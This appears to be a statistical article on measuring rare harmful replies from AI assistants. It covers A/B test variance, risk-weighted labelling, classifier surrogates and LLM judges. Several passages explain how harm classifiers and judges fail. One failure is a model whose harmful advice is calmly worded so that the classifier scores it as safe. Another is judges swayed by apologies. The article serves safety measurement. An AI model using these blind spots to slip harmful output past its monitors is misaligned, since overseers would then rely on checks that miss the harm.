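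Liou and Taylor (2020), in *Variance-Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments*, cut variance at Facebook by an average of 17% by giving less weight to users whose behaviour varied more. For a rare harm, a user's variance is almost the same as the user's risk. The same weighting would therefore underweight the users most likely to be harmed, and could hide the fact that a new model is worse only for them.

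### Which covariates are safe to use

A covariate is safe if the choice of arm could not have affected it. A user's country, language and past behaviour all qualify. So do the first message of the user's first conversation in the experiment and a classifier's estimate of how risky that message is, because the user writes it before either model has replied. The opening messages of later conversations are less safe, since a user who got a bad reply may ask something different next time or not come back.

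Later messages in the same conversation are unsafe for the same reason, and scores of the assistant's reply are worse still. Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, give the bias from adjusting for such a variable as

bias = −γ × (treatment mean − control mean)

where the means are those of the covariate and γ is its regression weight. Suppose the old model gives 10 harmful replies per million and the new one gives 20. A classifier catches 80% of the harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, so γ is almost exactly 1. The classifier flags eight replies per million in the control arm and 16 in the treatment arm. Adjusting for its flags would shrink the measured increase from ten per million to two. (Such a classifier could still be useful as a surrogate, in place of costly labels.)

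Some data recorded during an experiment can safely be used to reduce variance. For a linear adjustment, Lin and Crespo require only that the covariate has the same mean in both arms. They applied this to 29 experiments at the online marketplace Etsy, where the outcome was whether a customer bought something. They first adjusted using a model with 117 pre-experiment covariates. Adding 23 covariates from the experiment itself cut the remaining variance by a proportion similar to or larger than the first adjustment had.

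To choose the 23 covariates, Lin and Crespo dropped candidates whose values differed detectably between arms across the experiments. A covariate that passes this test may still be affected by the treatment, because the test may lack the power to detect a difference. They therefore also rely on knowledge of the product, and note that wrongly including a covariate can bias the result, while wrongly excluding one only reduces precision.

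In-experiment covariates are therefore of little use in safety tests. A useful covariate would have to identify conversations with a high chance of harm. The reply can do that, but it can't serve as a covariate because it is what differs between the arms.

### Counting only conversations that could differ

Many changes to an assistant affect only a small part of its traffic. A new filter for questions about medication doesn't change conversations about cooking, but harmful replies in those conversations still add noise to the comparison. Triggered analysis removes this noise by comparing only the conversations in which the two arms could have behaved differently.

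According to a rule of thumb in *Zero to Hero*, if 5% of users encounter the change, the variance of the estimated overall effect falls by a factor of about 20. For rare harms, the reduction depends instead on how much of the harm occurs in triggered conversations, because the noise in a rare count comes from the harmful events themselves. If a share s of those events occurs in triggered conversations, the variance falls to about s times its original value. A filter that acts on 5% of conversations would give the twentyfold reduction if those conversations contained 5% of the harm. If they contained 80% of it, as they might with a well-targeted filter, the variance would fall by only 20%.

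The gain can still be far larger than CUPED's. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a fifth of the harmful ones involve medication, and the filter halves that fifth. The overall rate of harm falls by 10%, and an ordinary test would need about 149 million conversations per arm to detect this. Counting only harm in the triggered conversations reduces the number to about 24 million. With c at 10, CUPED would reduce the 149 million by roughly 150,000.

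An advertising experiment on three million Yahoo! users showed a similar contrast for a more common outcome. *When Less Is More* reports that removing the half of sales that the ads could not have affected improved precision by 31%, as much as expanding the sample to 5.3 million users would have. Adjusting for covariates improved precision by only 5%, despite unusually rich data on each consumer.

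Triggered analysis requires knowing which control conversations the change would have affected. Deng and Hu (2015) describe the usual solution, counterfactual logging, in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*. To test a filter, the platform would run it in both arms, let it act only in the treatment arm, and log when it would have acted in the control arm.

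The analysis must then keep everything that the change could have influenced. Deng and Hu distinguish two kinds of analysis. One keeps only the sessions that contain a trigger, and the other keeps everything a user does from the first triggered session onwards. The first is more sensitive, but it assumes that the effect ends with the session. That assumption could easily be false for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

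They recommend checking the assumption by comparing the discarded sessions across arms, which should show no difference. When harms are rare, the check should also compare common measures such as conversation length, because the discarded sessions may contain too few harmful replies to reveal a problem.

To get the effect on all traffic, an analyst multiplies the triggered effect by the share of users who triggered. This works for counts per user, such as the number of harmful conversations, but can fail for rates that are calculated within each user and then averaged. In Deng and Hu's example, a feature saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the average across users is 26. The common shortcut multiplies the average triggered saving, 60, by the average share of triggered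 sessions, 0.3, and gets 18.

Variance reduction is harder for features that users must switch on, because nobody in the control arm can do so. In the *Zero to Hero* experiment, 5% of treated users activated the feature. Deng and colleagues predicted which control users would have activated it, and used the people the feature could not have affected to build a correction term that should average zero. The first version cut the variance 125-fold but failed a test of that zero average, so the estimate was biased. A version that also balanced the groups on activity during the experiment passed the test and still cut the variance 59-fold.

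None of this helps much when the change is an entirely new model, because two models will word almost every reply differently, so almost every conversation triggers. A developer would need a narrower trigger, such as only one of the two replies being harmful, and checking every conversation for that is expensive. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* proposes checking only a sample. In its simulations, the bias was close to zero with at most 0.1% of observations sampled, and in an empirical test the variance fell by 38%. But a sample that small would contain very few of the rare conversations in which only one reply is harmful.

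*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach to 25 Airbnb search-ranking experiments. It separated out the bookings that both the old and new rankings would probably have produced, which accounted for most of the noise and little of the effect. Leaving them out raised the number of statistically significant results from four to eight but introduced a small bias. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to set aside harmful replies that both models would have given to the same prompt. This requires running both models on that prompt, probably more than once because replies vary between samples.

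## How can a limited labelling budget measure a rare rate?

A platform with 100 million conversations a week and a harm rate of one in 100,000 has 1,000 harmful conversations a week. If its budget covers labelling 10,000 conversations chosen at random, it will find 0.1 harmful ones on average. The team can find more by using a classifier to sample risky conversations more often, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the team knows how likely it was to pick each conversation. Comparing two models is harder, because a classifier's scores may not mean the same thing for both.

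### Sampling by risk

Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the traffic, or one million conversations, and these include 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The team makes 10,000 draws, half from the flagged conversations and half from the rest. Each draw has a 1 in 2 million chance of selecting a particular flagged conversation and a 1 in 198 million chance of selecting a particular unflagged one.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator corrects for the uneven chances by dividing each harmful conversation by its probability of selection:

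estimated number of harmful conversations = (1/n) × sum of (yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of draws, yᵢ is 1 if the conversation on draw i is harmful and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of selection on a single draw. Each time a harmful conversation is drawn, it adds 2,000,000/10,000, or 200, to the estimate if it was flagged and 19,800 if it was not. A conversation with half the chance of selection counts twice as much when drawn, so the estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, provided every conversation has some chance of selection.

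The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which picks posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a classifier's risk score, then uses a language model to label them. In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size chosen by views alone.

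Finding more harmful conversations doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, though. If a group of N conversations contains H harmful ones and the team labels n of the group, the variance of the estimated number of harmful conversations is about

N × H / n

Adding this up over the flagged and unflagged groups shows how the split of 10,000 labels affects the result:

| Share of labels spent on flagged conversations | Harmful conversations found, on average | Standard error (true number: 1,000) |
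|---|---|---|
| 1% (a random sample) | 0.1 | 3,200 |
| 23% | 2.1 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 3,200 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 10,000 |

Using 90% of the labels on flagged conversations finds about 80 times as many harmful ones as a random sample does, but doesn't make the estimate of the overall rate more precise. It gives a very accurate total for the flagged group, but leaves only 1,000 labels for the other 99 million conversations. The 100 harmful conversations among those 99 million cause nearly all the remaining uncertainty.

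The variance is lowest when each group gets labels in proportion to √(N × H), which means choosing each conversation with probability proportional to the square root of its risk. Flagged conversations here are about 900 times as risky as the others, so the team should label them at about 30 times the rate. The unflagged conversations still get 77% of the labels because there are so many of them. (Choosing conversations in proportion to their risk, without the square root, gives the 90% row.)

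With the best split, the number of labels needed, as a fraction of what a random sample would need, is

(√(w × s) + √((1 − w) × (1 − s)))²

where w is the flagged share of traffic and s is the share of the harm it contains. A random sample needs about 1.5 million labels to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 to within 50%. The classifier in the example reduces that to about 260,000. If the flagged 1% contained 99% of the harm, 61,000 would be enough, and if it contained only half, the team would need 920,000. The harm that the classifier misses mostly determines the cost.

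A team rarely knows beforehand how much harm each group contains, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, point out that estimating this would itself take many labels. Their combined method instead divides the data into groups, gives each group labels in proportion to its size, and favours high scores only within each group. When used to estimate how often a classifier erred on a set of handwritten digits, it cut the mean squared error about ninefold compared with random sampling. On breast cancer data, it did 1.65 times better than random sampling, while weighting by score alone did slightly worse. On another set of digits, however, score weighting alone improved on random sampling by a factor of 3.4, and the combined method by only 2.2. The rarest errors in these tests occurred 0.44% of the time,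 hundreds of times as often as the harm in the example.

### One conversation can decide the estimate

When the team splits its labels evenly, 199 samples out of 200 contain no unflagged harmful conversation, and those samples give an average estimate of about 900. The remaining sample contains one, which adds 19,800 and brings the estimate to around 20,700. The average over many samples is the true count, 1,000, but a team that draws only one sample will usually get an estimate that is a little low and occasionally one that is about 20 times too high.

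The large weight is unavoidable because the conversation represents many similar ones that nobody labelled. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in importance sampling of model outputs, where a single rare failure can account for the whole estimate.

A typical sample, which contains no unflagged harmful conversations, is misleading in another way. The usual interval looks reasonable because it reflects only the handful of harmful conversations that were flagged. But by the rule of three, finding no harmful conversations among 5,000 unflagged ones is still consistent with up to 59,400 in the unflagged traffic. A random sample of 10,000 with no harmful conversations would have ruled out more than 30,000 in the whole population. So unless the team has other evidence that the classifier misses little, sampling by risk gives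 a weaker guarantee against a large amount of hidden harm, even though its estimate is more precise on average.

Platforms often summarise the effect of uneven weights as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. Dobi and colleagues use the standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

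where a is the weight of each item in the sample. For the even split it comes to about 5,100, which suggests that the 10,000 labels are worth only half as much as a random sample. In fact, the variance is less than a quarter of a random sample's. Kish's formula assumes that the weights have nothing to do with the outcome, whereas here the team gave small weights to the conversations most likely to be harmful.

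Applying the formula only to the harmful conversations in the sample is more informative. Four flagged conversations with a weight of 200 each and one unflagged conversation with a weight of 19,800 have an effective number of 1.08, so the five together provide little more information than one would.

Dobi and colleagues simulated how strongly a platform should favour high-scoring posts when sampling. Their synthetic population had 300,000 posts, with 0.48% of views going to violating ones, and each sample had 10,000 labels. They raised the score to the power γ before using it as a weight, so the score has no influence at γ = 0 and more influence as γ increases. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%, roughly the same narrowing as 3.4 times as many labels would give. At γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower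 still. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels.

The developer of an assistant can avoid some of that deterioration. The simulation estimated the total number of views from the same sample, so harmless posts with very low scores and very large weights also added noise. A developer knows how many conversations took place and can divide by that number, so harmless conversations contribute zero whatever their weight. Harmful conversations with low scores still add noise.

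The simulation also tested an outdated classifier. As its scores became less informative, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. The effective sample size barely changed because it depends only on the weights, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violating posts.

These results are for harms far more common than one in 100,000. In one policy area, Pinterest labels 10,000 posts a day and can typically detect a 5% change from one week to the next. Detecting a change that small requires the equivalent of roughly 900 equally weighted violating posts a day, so nearly a tenth of the labelled posts must violate policy. In the example above, labelling the same number of conversations yields between two and five harmful ones.

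The simplest protection against extreme weights is to draw part of the sample at random. If half the draws are random, no conversation can count for more than twice what it would in a fully random sample. Pinterest also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted posts. When an alert fires, specialists check the most influential posts before anyone treats the change as real, because one mistaken label on a heavily weighted post can look like a sharp rise in harm.

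### Reusing one set of labels for many experiments

An A/B test needs an estimate for each arm, which multiplies the labelling. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, calculate that labelling about 60,000 posts per arm per day across Pinterest's experiments would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each category of content. Pinterest instead uses the classifier's score as a surrogate, a cheap measurement in place of a costly label. The procedure has three steps:

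1. Take the daily labelled sample of the whole platform's traffic, sort it into buckets by classifier score, and estimate what share of views in each bucket are violating.
2. For each arm of each experiment, count from the logs what share of views falls into each bucket. This needs no labels.
3. Multiply each bucket's share of the arm's views by the bucket's violating share, and add up the results.

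In symbols, the estimate for an arm is

Σ (arm's share of traffic in bucket b) × (harmful share of bucket b)

An assistant with a harm rate of one in 100,000 might have these buckets:

| Score bucket | Harmful share of bucket | Control, conversations per million | Treatment, conversations per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in a million | 998,920 | 998,900 |
| Middle | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
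| High | 1 in 10 | 80 | 100 |
| **Estimated harmful** | | **10** | **12** |

The treatment arm has 20 more high-scoring conversations per million. If a tenth of those are harmful, the harm rate has risen by 20%.

Pinterest has run the system since January 2026 and applies it to about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day. The experiments need no extra labels because Pinterest already labels a daily sample to monitor the platform. In about 300 audits, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Even a perfect surrogate would fall short of 95% on this measure, since the direct estimate has sampling error too. But the audits include daily checks on the whole platform as well as checks on individual arms. The surrogate was calibrated on the whole platform and should do well there, so the 92% may overstate how well it does on an arm that behaves unusually.

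The audits also test levels, while a launch decision usually depends on the difference between arms. In what Xu and colleagues call Experiment A, Pinterest added filters for two categories of content and measured the effect both ways:

| | Direct labelling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 3.61% to 2.91% (down 19%) | 3.81% to 2.78% (down 27%) |
| Second category | 1.32% to 1.01% (down 24%) | 1.36% to 0.87% (down 36%) |

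The surrogate and direct labelling agree in sign, but the surrogate's estimates of the filters' effects are roughly 40% to 50% larger, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the methods agree in magnitude too. The directly labelled figures imply 95% intervals of about 0.42 to 0.98 and 0.16 to 0.46 percentage points for the two reductions, and the surrogate's estimates of 1.03 and 0.49 lie just above them. Chance could account for some of the gap, since the surrogate also has sampling error.

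The filters' design also gives a reason to expect a gap in this direction. They removed posts that scored above a threshold on the same classifiers that the surrogate uses, and other posts took their place. If the recommendation system chose similar posts that the classifier scored too low, the low-score buckets would have become more harmful than the calibration indicated, and the surrogate would have overstated the filters' benefit. An AI developer risks the same error if it uses a classifier to train or filter a new model and then measures the improvement with that classifier's scores.

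The surrogate has an advantage when changes are small. Experiment C targeted a small subcategory of content. Direct labelling gave a violating share of 3.83% in the control arm and 3.67% in the treatment arm, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The surrogate showed a reduction of about 4%, with a p-value below 0.001. It could detect the change partly because both arms use the same calibration. If Pinterest has misjudged how harmful a bucket is, the error affects both arms and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

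That p-value deserves some caution, however. Pinterest computes the difference for each day, then uses a sign test to check whether it was negative on more days than expected by chance. The test treats days as independent, but the same people stay in each arm throughout. If one arm happened to start with more people who like the targeted content, the difference would have the same sign every day. (The same test found no significant difference in Experiment B, which changed only an icon.) Even a real and consistent difference would show only that the mix of scores had changed, not that the scores still meant the same thing in both arms.

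### A new model can change what a score means

The surrogate assumes that conversations in the same bucket are equally likely to be harmful in both arms. The same assumption about posts is often reasonable at Pinterest, where an experiment typically changes which existing posts people see, so each post keeps its score and label. Even there, it sometimes fails. Xu and colleagues note that among posts with the same score for being AI-generated, the share that really are may differ between art and home decor.

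A new assistant model writes new replies, so the assumption is much less likely to hold. Suppose the new model gives twice as many harmful replies as the old one, and the scores of harmful replies are distributed as before. In a million conversations, the high bucket used to contain 8 harmful conversations and 72 harmless ones. It now contains 16 and 72, or 88 in total. The surrogate still counts a tenth of those 88 as harmful. Adding the other buckets gives an estimate of 10.8 harmful conversations per million, up 8% from 10, although the true rate has doubled to 20.

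The surrogate misses most of the increase because it treats the eight extra high-scoring conversations as the usual, mostly harmless mix, when all eight are harmful. A better classifier would reduce the error, but the surrogate would detect the full increase only if harmful and harmless conversations never shared a bucket.

Amazon's method for tracking defects in its product listings, described by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, assumes that the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same over time, rather than the harmful share of each bucket. This assumption would hold in the doubling example, where the classifier treats each harmful reply as it did before. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared the two assumptions on people's preferences between pairs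 of chatbot answers. They calibrated on data in which one side won 30% of the time and tested on data in which it won about 51% of the time. The method that assumed a fixed meaning for each score was off by 14 percentage points, while the method that assumed fixed error rates had an average error below 0.7 points. When harm is rare, however, using fixed error rates requires the team to know the false positive rate extremely accurately.

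Neither assumption holds if the new model's harmful replies look different from the old one's. A more capable model might give dangerous advice in a calm, well-organised way that the classifier scores as safe. If the harmful share of the low bucket rose from one in a million to six in a million, the overall rate would go from 10 to 15 per million. Neither method would detect the increase, because the number of conversations in each bucket would not change noticeably.

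A developer can test whether calibration carries over from one model to another. In their main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan collected answers to 4,961 prompts from five versions of an assistant. A cheap model scored every answer for quality, and a more capable model, GPT-5, supplied the reference scores. They learned the relation between the two sets of scores on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. This calibration carried over to a larger Llama model and to the original model with different instructions, but it failed for a version they had told to give unhelpful answers. The calibrated scores overstated that version's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

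The recommended audit of each new model uses 50 to 200 reference labels to check that the calibrated scores are right on average. This works for answer quality because every answer has some quality to measure. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, only about one in 500 audits of 200 random conversations would include a harmful one, so nearly every model would pass.

A developer could make the audit more useful by labelling within buckets. About 200 labels per arm from the high bucket would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in its harmful share from 10% to 20%. But detecting a rise from one in a million to six in a million in the low bucket would take about 2.2 million labels per arm. An affordable audit can therefore show whether outputs in the high bucket are still harmful as often as before, but not whether the new model produces more harmful outputs that the classifier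 misses.

### Fresh labels from each arm

Prediction-powered inference removes this bias by using some labels from each arm to correct the classifier's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. For an average such as a harm rate, the estimate is

average prediction over all conversations + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled ones

In the doubling example, the predictions for the treatment arm average 10.8 per million. In a large enough random sample of labelled conversations, the labels would exceed the predictions by 9.2 per million on average. Adding this difference to 10.8 gives the true rate of 20 per million. The same method also corrects for other errors in the predictions.

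The correction is valid only if the labelled conversations come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, a requirement that *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) states explicitly. Labels on the old model's replies therefore cannot correct predictions about the new model's, so each arm needs its own labels. *PPI++* also multiplies the predictions by a tuning factor that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative, so the result is essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

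Landesberg and Narayan tested a correction of this kind on their quality scores. The 95% intervals based on the cheap model's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs. When they calibrated the scores, added the correction term and allowed for uncertainty in the calibration, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

For rare harms, the method removes the bias but saves very few labels if the team chooses what to label at random. The fraction of labels it can save is the square of the correlation between prediction and label, the same quantity that limits CUPED. For the three buckets above, that is 8%. Weak predictions also save few labels when the outcome is common. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the human choices,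 which would save about 3% of the labels when estimating an average.

Choosing which conversations to label saves far more. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the two ideas. Let f be the prediction for a conversation, Y its true label and π the probability that the team labels it. Each conversation contributes f to the average, and each labelled one also contributes

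(Y − f) / π

Dividing by π serves the same purpose as in the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the prediction's typical error, measured as the square root of the average of (Y − f)². For a rare harm and a well-calibrated classifier, that error is almost exactly the square root of the risk, so the rule for sampling conversations in a single population applies here too.

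With the three buckets, the best choice of conversations to label cuts the number of labels needed by 89%. About 95% of the labels then go to the low bucket. Under random labelling, using the classifier's predictions saves only 8%. The classifier is therefore useful mainly for deciding what to label, and its predictions add almost nothing to the estimate.

Zrnic and Candès tested their method on survey questions about whether Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. Compared with a random sample without predictions, it needed over 85% fewer labels for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. It also needed about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with random labels. Those outcomes are common, and some settings that suit them don't suit rare harms. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper uses a measure of uncertainty that is proportional to the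 risk when the risk is small. In the earlier example with flagged conversations, that measure would put 90% of the labels on the flagged group and be no better than random sampling. The paper also recommends mixing in some random labelling in case the classifier is confident and wrong. If the example used an equal mixture of uncertainty-based and random labelling, the variance would fall to about a fifth of a random sample's.

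A poor classifier can make active labelling worse than random labelling. The estimate remains unbiased, but it can become very noisy. When Zrnic and Candès trained their model on only ten survey responses, random labelling did better until they updated the model with the new labels as they arrived. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) identifies a mismatch between the training data and the data under study as one cause of unreliable uncertainty scores, and a newly trained assistant creates this mismatch. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smoother labelling rule from the data instead of relying directly on the classifier's uncertainty scores. To learn such a rule for a rare harm, a team would first need enough harmful examples to see where the classifier goes wrong.

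All of these methods save labels, and none of them creates harmful events. The variance formula in Zrnic and Candès shows the limit. For an arm with n conversations, the variance of the estimated rate is

(1/n) × {variance of Y + average of [(Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]}

If the team labels everything, π is 1 for every conversation and the second term disappears. The remaining variance is that of an ordinary A/B test with complete labels, and no choice of classifier or labelling rule can reduce it. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 harmful conversations per million, each arm needs about 43 million conversations, even if labels are free and perfect.

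Pinterest's surrogate can get below this limit only by assuming that each bucket is equally harmful in both arms. With the three buckets, it would then need about 3.5 million conversations per arm to detect the same rise. It needs fewer because it counts high-scoring conversations, which are eight times as common as harmful ones, and ignores random variation in which ones turn out to be harmful. Fresh labels can replace the assumption with evidence, but the requirement then rises back to at least 43 million.

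## What if the judge errs more often than the assistant?

The traffic and labelling requirements so far mostly assume correct labels, but the judge, meaning the person or model that labels a conversation harmful or harmless, also makes mistakes. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time makes about ten mistakes for every harmful conversation. Most of its flags are false, and a tiny difference in how it treats two models can look like a large difference in harm. Having people check the flagged conversations removes most of the false flags with little effort. It doesn't recover the harm that the judge missed, and it works only as well as the reviewers agree with each other.

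### Why most flags are false

A judge's recall, r, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harm is p, then

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations, p, is one in 10,000, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million conversations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 1.09 in 1,000, nearly 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. If the true rate doubles, the number of flags rises by about 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180.

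| True rate | Measured rate | False share of flags | Rise in measured rate if harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.0 in 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.90 in 1,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.09 in 1,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.9% |

In reporting its mental-health figures, OpenAI similarly warns that even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease affects one person in 10,000. A false positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce the company's whole estimate of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

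MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to check its products' replies for failures such as mishandled crises and false claims. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of these judges raised 4,002 flags on synthetic test cases, and only 24 were correct. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not changed. Any comparison over time therefore needs either the same version of the judge throughout or old conversations judged again with the new one.

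### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting a language-model judge's flag rate for its errors. If a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 1.00 in 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 1.09 in 1,000 outputs overall, the correction subtracts 1.00 in 1,000 from 1.09 in 1,000 and divides by 0.899 (0.900 minus 0.001), which gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

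The two numbers in the subtraction are almost equal, so a small error in f changes the corrected rate a lot. If f is really 0.10% but the team believes it is 0.09%, the corrected rate comes out at 2.1 in 10,000. If the team believes it is 0.11%, the rate comes out negative.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their interval. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is about

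[Var(measured rate) + p² × Var(r) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)] / (r − f)²

where Var(r) and Var(f) are the variances of the team's estimates of r and f. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more conversations, which is cheap. The second is tiny because p² is tiny: a hundred representative harmful examples are enough to keep the error from recall to about 7% of the rate. That leaves the false positive rate. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 to within 50%, the team would have to run the judge on 1.9 million conversations known to be harmless.

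By contrast, one illustration in Lee and colleagues' paper needs only about 200 human labels, because the goal is an interval narrower than ten percentage points. Ten percentage points is a thousand times the harm rate here. Lee and colleagues also suggest a pilot of about ten examples of each kind to decide how to split the remaining labels. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten harmless examples would include a false flag only 1% of the time, so the pilot would provide almost no information about f.

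A judge that flags none of 1,000 harmless examples could still, by the rule of three, have a false positive rate of up to 0.3%, which is 30 times a true rate of one in 10,000. To show that false flags add no more than a tenth to that true rate, the team needs 300,000 harmless examples with no false flags. For a true rate of one in ten million, it needs 300 million.

At these rates, using the judge takes more human labels than doing without it. People could estimate a harm rate of one in 10,000 to within 50% by labelling a random sample of 154,000 conversations. Rogan-Gladen needs 12 times as many labels because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores what they show about the assistant. It needs fewer labels than direct labelling only if the judge's false positive rate, f, is below about r² × p, which means f must be lower than the rate of harm, p.

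The same difficulty affects pass-or-fail tests. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that certifies a model only if its failure rate is below a chosen limit, after allowing for the judge's estimated errors. In the paper's main comparison, the limit is 25% and the test uses 100 human labels alongside 10,000 labels from the judge. Even then, the test has noticeably less power than it would if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly. With a limit of one in 10,000, the judge from the example and 10,000 known harmless conversations, a model that never gave a harmful reply would pass only about 5% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 760,000 known harmless conversations. Without a judge, people could certify the same model by reading 30,000 conversations and finding no harmful replies.

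Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more precise than Rogan-Gladen. With this judge, though, it would save only about 7% of the 154,000 labels.

### When the judge treats the arms differently

A comparison between two models is easier in one respect. If the judge has the same recall and false positive rate in both arms, the false flags cancel on average:

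measured difference = (r − f) × true difference

The estimated difference between arms keeps the right sign and shrinks by about 10% in the example. But false flags add noise, so detecting a doubling from one in 10,000 takes 2.2 million conversations per arm with this judge, compared with 235,000 with perfect labels.

The judge's errors don't cancel if their rates differ between arms. Suppose two models are equally harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 0.11% of the new model's harmless conversations and 0.10% of the old one's. The measured rate rises by one in 10,000, as it would if real harm had slightly more than doubled. With 2.2 million conversations per arm, the new model would appear significantly more harmful 87% of the time, and with more traffic, nearly every time. Differing error rates can also hide harm. If the true rate doubles while the judge's recall falls from 90% to 45%, the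 measured rate barely changes.

Fiedler gives a case in which judge error reversed a comparison. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard exam set. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two judge models scored it 12 to 13 points lower than Qwen. Applying Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models widened this false gap to between 22 and 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the correction magnified the resulting error by dividing it by r − f, which was small.

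Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed the confident mistake, but the resulting intervals were about as wide as the entire 0-to-1 accuracy scale. Prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but put its lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true size.

Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model and the difference between the models. A small gap does not guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the shared correction produced a false difference even though the gap was compatible with zero. The check is even weaker for rare harm. In the example with false positive rates of 0.10% and 0.11%, r − f is 0.8990 for one model and 0.8989 for the other. This seemingly negligible gap is enough to make harm appear to double. Detecting it reliably would take about 1.6 million known harmless conversations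 from each arm.

A new model could change the judge's errors without becoming more or less harmful in several ways, such as by using a different tone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two replies was safer. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic one. In a more realistic test with replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies moved its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier and were choosing between replies, so the effect may differ in size for current judges that label one reply at a time. But agreement with human labels did not reliably predict which judges would resist such changes in wording, so a good validation score is only weak evidence that a judge will resist them.

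The evidence on whether a reply's length biases judges is mixed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that rewording a reply to make it longer moved win rates by less than 2.5 points. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that answered at once were particularly vulnerable to padding in the worse of two replies. It also found that judges that reasoned first were more consistent on every bias tested.

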